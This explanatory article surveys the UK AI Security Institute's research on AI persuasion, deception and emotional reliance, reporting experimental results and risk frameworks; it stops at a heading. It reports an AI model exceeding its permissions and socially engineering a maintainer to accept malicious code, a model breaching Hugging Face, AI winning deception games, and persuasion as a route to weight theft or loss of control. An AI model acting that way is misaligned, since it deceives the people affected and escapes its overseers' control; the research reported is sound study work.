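# The UK AI Security Institute's Human Influence team and its studies of AI persuasion, manipulation and emotional reliance

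## What is the Human Influence team, and how does it measure influence?

The Human Influence team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies how AI systems change what people believe, do and feel. It mainly runs experiments in which researchers recruit large numbers of people, have them talk with a chatbot, and measure how the conversation affected them. The chatbots run on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

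AISI is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff test advanced AI models, some before release, and share their findings with policymakers, other governments and the companies that build the models.

The team grew out of AISI's earlier work on the societal impacts of AI. The oldest post AISI files under the Human Influence name, dated 25 September 2024, is about whether people want AI to be more human-like. By 2025 human influence was one of six risk domains in AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, alongside cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems and societal resilience. Human influence covers AI's effects on the person in the conversation, while societal resilience, which AISI took up in 2025, covers its effects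 on things like markets, jobs and infrastructure.

According to an AISI job advertisement that closed in June 2026, the team's current remit is to study when, why and how the most capable AI systems influence attitudes and behaviour, identify risks to people's agency and wellbeing, and develop ways to reduce those risks. Besides persuasion, its topics include advice-giving, sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), anthropomorphism (people's tendency to treat a machine as a person) and emotional relationships with AI.

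The team does much of this work with universities, and some of the researchers hold posts at both. Kobi Hackenburg, first author of the main persuasion papers, is at both AISI and the University of Oxford, as is Christopher Summerfield. Besides these two, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) involved Caroline Wagner, Ed Saunders and Hannah Rose Kirk from AISI, and its outside partners were Helen Margetts of Oxford, Luke Hewitt of Stanford and Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics. Kirk led the team's trial of emotional attachment to AI. The team's large study of political persuasion, published in *Science* on 4 December 2025, came from the same institutions and MIT, according to the Oxford Internet Institute.

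### What counts as influence

Team member Anna Gausen set out the team's working definitions in her December 2025 talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*. Influence happens when an AI system convinces a person to do, believe or feel something that they otherwise would not have (Gausen, 2025). This definition is counterfactual because it compares what a person did after talking to the AI with what the same person would have done without it. Nobody can observe both, so the team uses experiments to get around the problem.

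Gausen divides the ability to influence into three capabilities. Deception is the ability to misinform a user deliberately and strategically. Persuasion is the ability to convince users directly to adopt beliefs or take actions. Relationship-seeking is the ability to produce replies that encourage the user to treat the AI as a social partner, for instance by mirroring their emotions. In practice the three overlap. For example, a chatbot may lie to win an argument, or use the rapport it has built with someone to persuade them more easily.

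Gausen's list does not include manipulation, and researchers disagree about how it relates to persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any attempt to change beliefs or actions through communication, and manipulation as the kind of persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. The Oxford academic Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion more narrowly, as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate from it.

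The broad usage of "persuasion" fits the team's political experiments better, because their headline results measure how much participants' agreement with a statement changes. If a participant's agreement goes from 40 to 50 on a 100-point scale, the result is the same whether the chatbot offered a sound argument or an invented statistic. To find out how much of the persuasion was manipulation, researchers have to check the transcripts for what the chatbot told people.

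Akbulut and colleagues counted how often a model used manipulative tactics, and separately measured how far people's beliefs and behaviour shifted. Across nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, the count did not consistently predict the shift. A safety test that only counts tactics could therefore rank models wrongly.

The team uses games to study deception. In one game described in AISI's research agenda, a detective chats with a target and tries to work out the target's gender. The target is told either to be honest or to lie, and an AI can play either part. Gausen reports that 16,000 people played deception games in which they had an incentive to withhold information if their partner was an AI, and that the AI systems were better than humans at getting the secret out of them. Given that incentive, an AI that won had presumably passed for human. This is a fairly specific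 kind of deception, so it would be a stretch to conclude that AI is better than people at lying in general.

### Five ways to test for it

Gausen lists five methods of evaluating influence, in rising order of cost and complexity:

- A refusal benchmark is a fixed set of requests that checks whether a model will agree to influence someone in ways it should not.
- In an automated conversation, a simulated user talks with the model over many turns, and researchers watch for manipulative behaviour to emerge.
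- In red teaming, experts try to provoke the model into bad behaviour.
- Usage monitoring means analysing chat logs after a model's release.
- In a randomised controlled trial, real people talk with AI systems under conditions that the researchers assign by chance.

The automated methods are the most common because a developer can rerun them on every new model. The Human Influence team also uses them, and in June 2026 AISI released RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask. Gausen objects to relying on these methods because they examine only the model's side of the conversation. Whether an argument works also depends on who hears it, what they already thought, how long the exposure lasts, and the setting. A simulated user can replace a person only to the extent that the simulation is accurate, which is uncertain. Akbulut and colleagues similarly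 conclude that an attempt at manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view.

Chat logs come from real people in real life, but those people choose whether to discuss immigration or their loneliness with a chatbot. Those who do may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their opinions and moods. Random assignment removes that difference, apart from chance variation, which is why the team regards randomised trials as the gold standard.

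Trials are slow and expensive. Researchers also cannot ethically cause serious harm to measure it, so the outcomes they study tend to be mild. Google DeepMind warns that behaviour in its controlled trials does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them.

### Inside a persuasion experiment

Most of the persuasion experiments follow one pattern. Participants read a statement, for example that the government should raise taxes on air travel, and rate their agreement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each of them to a persuasion group, whose members chat with a model instructed to argue for a particular side, or to a control group, where there is no attempt to persuade them. At the end, everyone rates the statement again.

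The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement between the two groups, in percentage points. Suppose both groups start at 50, the persuasion group ends at 61 and the control group ends at 52. The effect is 9 points, not 11, because the control group moved 2 points without a persuader, perhaps because they had thought about the question a little longer.

The measured effect depends partly on what the control group does, which matters when comparing studies. In the DeepMind experiments, the control group read information cards that already favoured one side, so the effect is what the chatbot added beyond those cards. It would probably have been larger against a control group that read nothing.

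These studies need to be large to detect small differences between chatbots. Suppose that people's final ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible on a 100-point scale. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is 30 × √(2/1000), or about 1.3 points. That is precise enough to detect an effect of 9 points, but not to tell whether one chatbot is a single point more persuasive than another. Researchers can reduce the error by adjusting for people's initial ratings, which account for much of the variation in their final ones. If the two ratings correlate at 0.8, the standard error falls to about 0.8 points. Reducing it further requires more people, and AISI wanted to compare 19 models on more than 700 political issues in the *Science* study.

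Such comparisons often involve two properties of a model. One is scale, which the team's studies measure by the amount of computation used in the model's initial training. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In initial training, a program feeds the model huge amounts of text and adjusts the parameters so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. More parameters and more text both require more computation. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter per fragment of text, so training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10²² operations.

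The other property is post-training, the further training developers give a model after that initial stage to shape how it behaves in conversation. They may show it examples of good replies, or have it write many replies and reinforce those that score well. The model's strengths depend on what the scoring rewards. Developers usually reward helpful and safe replies, but someone else could reward replies that change minds.

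The distinction matters for policy because few organisations can pay for the largest initial training runs, while far more can afford to post-train a model someone else has released. Gausen reported that the team had used post-training to make small, openly available models as persuasive as frontier models, the most advanced at the time.

Published totals for the number of people the team has studied differ. Gausen's figure was "nearly 100,000", the sum of about 77,000 people in the political persuasion study, 16,000 in the deception games and 3,500 in the trial of relationship-seeking AI. A year later, AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) gave a total of over 80,000 across dozens of studies. The later total is smaller, probably because the two counts include different studies. The political persuasion study, published in *Science*, accounts for most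 of the participants in either total.

### Why a security institute studies persuasion

The team studies AI influence partly because it may harm users directly. Gausen cites reported cases of suicide, fraud and conspiracy belief in which AI influence seems to have played a part, but acknowledges that cause and effect are still poorly understood. In its research agenda, AISI also raises the concern that as people hand more decisions to AI systems, the same system could steer very large groups at once.

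Influence can also be a step toward another kind of disaster. Developers can confine a dangerous model with technical barriers, but people control those barriers, and a model that can persuade an employee to help it may not need to break through. Gausen gives two examples of risks where people are the weak link: theft of a model's weights (its parameters, which are all anyone needs to run a copy) and loss of control, where an AI system acts beyond human oversight.

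AISI has since seen something close to this. In the summer of 2026, a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what it had permission to do. Among other things, it used social engineering, which means manipulating people rather than attacking machines, to try to get the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. AISI also cites reports of state-linked groups that use AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and of extremists who use it to recruit. These cases suggest that the subject is broader than election adverts, though AISI notes that they do not show how effective AI influence is.

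### Is persuasion a frontier risk?

Institutions that agree on the danger of AI-designed pathogens or cyberattacks disagree about the danger of AI persuasion. In December 2023, OpenAI made persuasion one of four risk categories in its Preparedness Framework, which governs how the company tests for severe dangers, but it removed the category in April 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI instead addresses persuasion through its rules for how its models should behave, its restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

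Under its revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion would probably fail this test, because its harms tend to build up slowly over many people and propaganda is hardly new. The framework still covers social engineering, such as tricking an engineer into revealing a password, but only as part of a model's ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. It does not cover a model that shifts a million voters by two points.

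Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objecting that persuasion was no longer even in the framework's second tier, for risks that need more research. He called including persuasion one of the best things about the original framework. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader question for society and regulators.

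OpenAI may replace the 2025 text. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the plans in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cover monitoring, alignment and computer security, and don't mention persuasion. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version as the current one.

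Google DeepMind, by contrast, has added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, as King (2026) describes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*. The level is meant to flag models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. DeepMind calls the level exploratory, but it has already tested Gemini 3 Pro for the capability. The category is narrower than the one OpenAI dropped because it excludes persuasion by honest argument.

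The European Union also regulates manipulation rather than persuasion as such. The AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI likewise defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They see a practical difficulty in this, because before a model's release evaluators can reliably observe only how it behaves. No ethics board would let evaluators inflict significant harm on volunteers to test whether a model can cause it. Evaluators can measure smaller changes, in opinions or in what people do with modest sums of money, but must then argue about what those changes imply for the harms the law covers.

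## What makes a chatbot persuasive?

Many of a language model's abilities improve as developers make it larger. If persuasion follows the same pattern, the companies with the most computing power will also have the most persuasive AI. Before the AISI experiments, an Oxford-led team tested whether larger models are more persuasive. For *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 models write short political arguments and measured how much each model's arguments changed readers' views.

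The smallest model had 70 million parameters. The largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two of the most advanced at the time, which the researchers assumed had 300 billion each because their makers don't disclose the sizes. They gave the 22 open models the same short training in following instructions, so that differences between them would come mainly from size. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of 10 US policy issues, such as border restrictions and assisted suicide. The 25,982 American participants each read one of these 720 messages, a message by a human writer, or nothing, and then gave their opinion.

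A model of average size moved readers by 5.77 points. The effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in size. Going from 10 to 100 billion parameters therefore adds only as much as going from 1 to 10 billion. Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, did not differ significantly from Claude 3 Opus in persuasiveness, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

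The returns may shrink even faster than that. The best-fitting curve levels off, and it predicts that a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion. A power law, which fit somewhat worse, predicts a gain of perhaps 5 points, so the forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that larger models may have been more persuasive mostly because they could reliably write a coherent argument, which small models often failed to do. The gains from size would then flatten because the best models had no room left to improve on this. The researchers scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 persuaded essentially nobody, while the two frontier models got full marks. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, size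 no longer predicted persuasiveness. Message length, readability and emotional language did not predict it either. But this analysis was exploratory, and the score may stand in for some other ability that grows with size.

A 200-word message also leaves little room for a strong model's abilities to make a difference, and nobody had trained these models to persuade. The AISI study covered both conversation and training for persuasion.

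### The *Science* study

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments that the team ran with UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. One compared models of different sizes, one tested ways of training models to persuade, and one focused on commercial models that were at the frontier in May 2025. In all, participants discussed 707 political statements with 19 models. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

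A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's views 2.94 points more than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points. Part of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

The researchers also checked the accuracy of what the chatbots told people. They used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 checkable claims from about 91,000 conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted claims scoring 50 or less as inaccurate. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their scores agreed well with the AI's, with a correlation of 0.84. However, every message in the sample came from one version of GPT-4o, so the ratings may be less reliable for other models.

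The experiments drew 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part in more than one experiment, according to a correction *Science* issued on 4 February 2026. News coverage and the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) had reported about 77,000 participants. The total of nearly 100,000 people in Gausen's talk also counted many people more than once. This probably changes the results very little, because the researchers assigned people to conditions again in each experiment and compared them with that experiment's own control group. But the sample was narrower than it looked, and many participants had practice at arguing with a chatbot.

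### Model scale

To isolate the effect of scale, the researchers gave open models of very different sizes the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of 1.83 points (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). Across all the models, including commercial ones, the gain was 1.59 points. As in the study of written messages, each further gain of the same amount requires multiplying the model's size again.

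Among commercial models alone, the estimated effect of scale was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, which is too wide to tell whether scale had stopped mattering. Companies post-train their models in different and undisclosed ways, which can hide the effect of scale. For example, GPT-4o as of March 2025 moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3, although those two models were trained with an estimated five and twelve times as much computation, roughly, as GPT-4o.

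The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored only 8.6 points. Across all the conditions in which the researchers compared the two versions, the difference was 3.50 points. By contrast, according to the fitted line, training a frontier model with 10 times the computation would add 1.59 points, and 100 times would add 3.19. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap between the two versions to post-training, assuming that OpenAI built both at the same scale. OpenAI's methods are not public, but the assumption is reasonable.

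### Training a chatbot to persuade

The team also post-trained models specifically for persuasion. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. It added 0.26 points, an effect indistinguishable from zero.

The other method used a reward model, a second model that scores candidate replies. It worked like this:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o and recorded how each participant's opinion had changed.
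2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict that change from the conversation up to any given point.
3. In a new conversation, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, or 20 in the experiment on commercial models.
4. The reward model scored every candidate, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted persuasiveness.
5. The participant answered, and the process started again.

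The chatbot's parameters stay the same. All the gain comes from choosing among replies it might have written anyway, so it depends on how well the reward model ranks them and how much they differ in persuasiveness. If the persuasiveness of candidate replies follows a bell curve, the best of 12 will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 20 about 1.9. When the replies are nearly identical, the standard deviation is small, so even perfect ranking adds very little.

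The reward model increased the persuasiveness of Meta's open Llama models by 2.32 points, but that of commercial models by only about 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest the gain was smaller because commercial models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

The study's headline figure, that post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, comes from the most favourable comparison, in which the reward model took the smaller Llama (8 billion parameters) from 5.93 points to 8.97. The larger Llama (405 billion) improved by 28%, and commercial models improved by about 6% on average.

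The small model's result still matters because a model that can run on a laptop became as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone running a covert influence campaign could download such a model and avoid a commercial developer's safeguards. However, the reward model in this experiment was a version of GPT-4o trained through OpenAI's service, so the complete system was neither small nor independent of a large company. It is not known whether a small reward model would choose replies as well. On the other hand, the reward model chose only among replies written under the same instructions, and the researchers expect larger gains from a wider choice.

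### Does post-training matter more than scale?

AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* presents the result under the heading "Post-training matters more than model scale". This is true of the next gains in persuasiveness at the frontier, but not of the full range of models in the study.

 

The smallest of the uniformly trained models took about 7.2 × 10²¹ operations to train and the largest about 3.8 × 10²⁵, a range of roughly 3.7 orders of magnitude. At 1.83 points per order of magnitude, scale accounts for a difference of nearly 7 points. The smallest model moved people by 1.24 points and the largest by 8.70, which is consistent with this estimate. No difference in post-training in the study had nearly as large an effect.

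The larger of the two Llama models took about 50 times as much computation to train as the smaller one. Without a reward model, the larger one was 3.5 points more persuasive in the experiment on size and 1.7 points more persuasive in the experiment on training. Adding a reward model to the smaller one made it 3.0 points more persuasive, so the reward model helped about as much as the fiftyfold increase in computation.

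AISI's claim is more convincing as a forecast. Frontier developers have already had most of the benefit of scale, and another tenfold increase in computation would cost much more than most changes to post-training, for a predicted gain of 1.6 points. But the 3.50-point gap between the GPT-4o versions is the largest post-training effect the researchers found at the frontier, and they compared it with the average gain from scale. Their own reward model added less to the persuasiveness of commercial models than the predicted gain from a tenfold increase in computation.

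### Instructions and personal data

In every persuasive conversation, the chatbot received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The basic instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Most of the others came from research on how people persuade each other. Deep canvassing, for example, means drawing out someone's views and listening before making any argument, and moral reframing means tying a position to values the listener already holds.

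The most effective instruction was to give people lots of facts and evidence. It produced an average effect of 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic instruction's 8.34. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. These techniques could still work when humans use them, because people may respond differently to a sympathetic listener when they know it is a machine.

The results from the experiment on commercial models show how the instructions compared:

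| Instruction | Claims per conversation | Average agreement afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Give facts and evidence | 21.8 | 74.5 |
| Use any mix of the strategies | 12.4 | 73.6 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | 12.8 | 72.8 |
| Basic instruction | 4.3 | 71.7 |
| Tell stories | 6.9 | 70.9 |
| Show that other people agree | 12.0 | 70.8 |
| Moral reframing | 2.1 | 69.9 |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | 68.2 |

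Personalisation had much less effect than expected. Since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the use of personal data in the 2016 Brexit and Trump campaigns, many people have feared that AI will find the most persuasive argument for each voter. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had already found no significant advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to individual readers.

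The *Science* study tested personalisation more thoroughly. Depending on the experiment, the researchers put a participant's initial opinion and reasons into the chatbot's instructions, fine-tuned models on personalised conversations, or gave the reward model the participant's age, gender, party and other details. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added as much as 1 point. The interval, from 0.22 to 0.64, excludes zero, so the effect is probably real but small. Tailoring can only help much if different people respond to quite different arguments, and these results suggest they mostly don't. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of tailoring during the conversation, because even a chatbot with no personal data can respond to what someone tells it.

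### Information density

Because the factual instruction succeeded, the researchers looked at information density, the number of checkable claims a chatbot makes in a conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Information density could account for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models. The pattern also held when the researchers replaced GPT-4o's count of claims with participants' ratings of how much they had learned, so it is not just a result of how GPT-4o counts.

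This is good evidence that information matters, but it does not prove that adding claims changes minds. The researchers randomised the instructions, so the finding that asking for facts made chatbots more persuasive is causal, but they did not randomise the number of claims by itself. A chatbot told to give evidence may also write longer replies, sound more confident or organise its argument better, and any of these could explain part of the effect. The correlation is also imprecise because there were only eight instructions to compare. The estimate is 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

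Some of the results don't fit this explanation well. In the table above, chatbots that tried to show that other people agreed made nearly three times as many claims as those with the basic instruction, but were slightly less persuasive. The reward model also increased the Llama models' output by 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for a gain of about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32. Most of it probably came from something other than the number of claims, such as a better choice of arguments.

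A cleaner test would vary only the amount of information. The team's later contests between AI and human persuaders came closer to this by slowing the AI to human speed.

### Accuracy

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made the chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made about 28 claims per conversation instead of 9, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Newer models were not always more accurate. GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims more often than GPT-3.5, which came out more than two years earlier.

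To estimate what someone could achieve by combining every method, the researchers looked at the 500 conversations whose conditions a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. The average effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across the study. Among people who initially disagreed with the statement, it was about 26 points.

In their July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that chatbots in the most persuasive conditions made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or about 6.6 false claims. (The accepted version of the paper gives 22.5 claims and 30.0%, or about 6.8 false claims.) The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate, or about 0.9 false claims. People in the most persuasive conditions therefore received roughly seven times as many false claims as in the average conversation,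 but also more than three times as many accurate ones, about 15.5 compared with 4.7.

The evidence suggests that the chatbots did not win people over by lying. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, its effect was 0.73 points lower than with the ordinary factual instruction, a difference that could easily be chance. Across the study, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. Under the factual instruction, Grok-3 made about 35 claims per conversation, more than half of them inaccurate, yet it was less persuasive than GPT-4.5, which made 22 claims and got most of them right.

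The fabrication test was fairly weak, because telling Llama to make things up raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The experiment therefore cannot show how persuasive a few well-chosen lies would be. A false claim that a rival policy had killed people might be much more persuasive than a wrong date or a misremembered percentage, but the accuracy scores do not distinguish between them.

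AISI suggests that the falsehoods arise because a chatbot that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and starts using weaker material. If so, anyone who trains a chatbot purely to persuade may spread misinformation without intending to. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy does not seem inevitable, though. Supervised fine-tuning made the Llama models' claims more accurate by 4.9 percentage points without making the models less persuasive.

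## Can AI out-persuade experts, and does the effect last or matter outside experiments?

The AISI experiments described so far mostly compared chatbots with one another. As recently as 2024, chatbots seemed unable to out-persuade a skilled person. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), spoken conversations with that model shifted people's opinions only 65% as much as conversations with a human did.

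Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled human persuaders who had a financial incentive to succeed. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people, and registered their plans before collecting data.

The first three experiments were designed like the team's earlier ones, with ten UK policy positions, except that participants chatted by text with either an AI or a human and didn't know which. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and they were given the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* study, which was to use facts and evidence.

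The human persuaders came from four groups: ordinary survey workers, the top performers from a four-round tournament of 1,154 such workers, competitive debaters, and canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten policy positions and did about eight hours of paid research on them. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. All except the ordinary survey workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

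| Human persuaders | Number | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Even the best human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

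The first version of the paper, from June 2026, had a broader conclusion. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, quoted its description of the losing side as "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit" in the newsletter *Import AI 462*. The revised version refers only to the experts tested and to conversation by text. The narrower claim is more defensible because the researchers tested no politicians, negotiators or salespeople, and everyone was talking to a stranger. The chat software also disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A real campaign worker could paste in a prepared answer, which matters because the AI's advantage depended on how much it could write and how fast.

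### Why the AI won

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap by coaching the humans and slowing down the AI.

Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 comes from the first experiment alone; the 4.6 in the table uses the AI's average across three experiments.) The debaters' improvement accounts for only about half of the narrowing,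 because the AI also did slightly worse the second time.

Slowing the AI down worked much better. When the researchers limited its messages to roughly the debaters' length and made it wait about 92 seconds before replying, its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage comes from information density. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims could account for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants also rated the restricted AI's arguments as much weaker and said they learned much less from it, but they felt only somewhat less understood.

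This is stronger evidence than the *Science* study offered, because the researchers deliberately reduced the AI's output. But they changed speed, length and the number of claims all at once, and the numbers don't fit perfectly. The debaters' 54% increase amounted to 1.6 claims, which implies that they made fewer than five per conversation after coaching, while the restricted AI made 12. The AI became 4.2 points less persuasive when it went from 37 claims to 12, so on the same logarithmic scale, its remaining lead in claims should have made it about 3.5 points more persuasive than the debaters. Instead they tied, so the debaters apparently got more out of each claim.

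Asking for facts doesn't make every model more persuasive, either. In an experiment with Americans, Chen, Kalla and Le (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026) gave four models the same factual instruction. It made no difference on average but made GPT-4.1 less persuasive. GPT-4.1 increased the share of people holding the desired view by 17.1 percentage points when simply asked to persuade, and by 12.7 points when given the factual instruction.

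### From opinions to actions

People can change their answer on a survey without changing anything they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the first experiment, people the AI tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had a neutral chat. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points.

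In the second experiment, giving people information about the issue increased support for the petition more than any of the other seven strategies, but increased signing the least. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. One explanation is that the two outcomes involve different people. Opinions moved mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did and only needed prompting.

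Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between a condition's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, so they warn that studies of opinions alone may mislead. The warning is reasonable, but this result is weak evidence for it. The first experiment compared only 15 conditions, so a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one of about 0.5.

For the fourth contest, the team therefore changed the AI's instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 now gave concrete facts about what a donation to Save the Children achieves. Its opponents were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p per person, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points.

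The difference is large, but the canvassers' figure is imprecise, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.6. The sums are also tiny, and people may give away a pound they have just been given more readily than their own money. Linch (2026), writing for the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the study overstates its result for this reason. The canvassers also had to work by text, without using their voices or faces. The study is therefore weak evidence about persuading someone on a doorstep to set up a monthly payment.

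### How long the effect lasts

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they talked with GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. Lin and colleagues, who studied chatbots that campaigned for presidential candidates, also found weaker but visible effects after a month, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

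The effects of human persuasion fade too. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) describes a Yale-led experiment on immigration that compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher. After five weeks, the chatbot's effect had fallen from 0.36 to 0.21 points on a five-point scale, and the video's from 0.35 to 0.20.

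The longest follow-up comes from the contests with experts. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated the policy positions again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI still led by 1.5 points. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect an effect on donations from either the AI or the canvassers.

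The follow-up was not part of the registered plan, but it helps with one worry about these studies, that participants tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. Politeness is unlikely to explain an answer that is still different ten months later. How much the fading matters to a campaign depends on timing. A conversation the week before an election could still have most of its effect on polling day, whereas one held the previous winter would be almost useless. Talking to the same chatbot every day, perhaps out of attachment to it, might renew the effect each time, but the experiments did not test this.

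### How people received the 2025 studies

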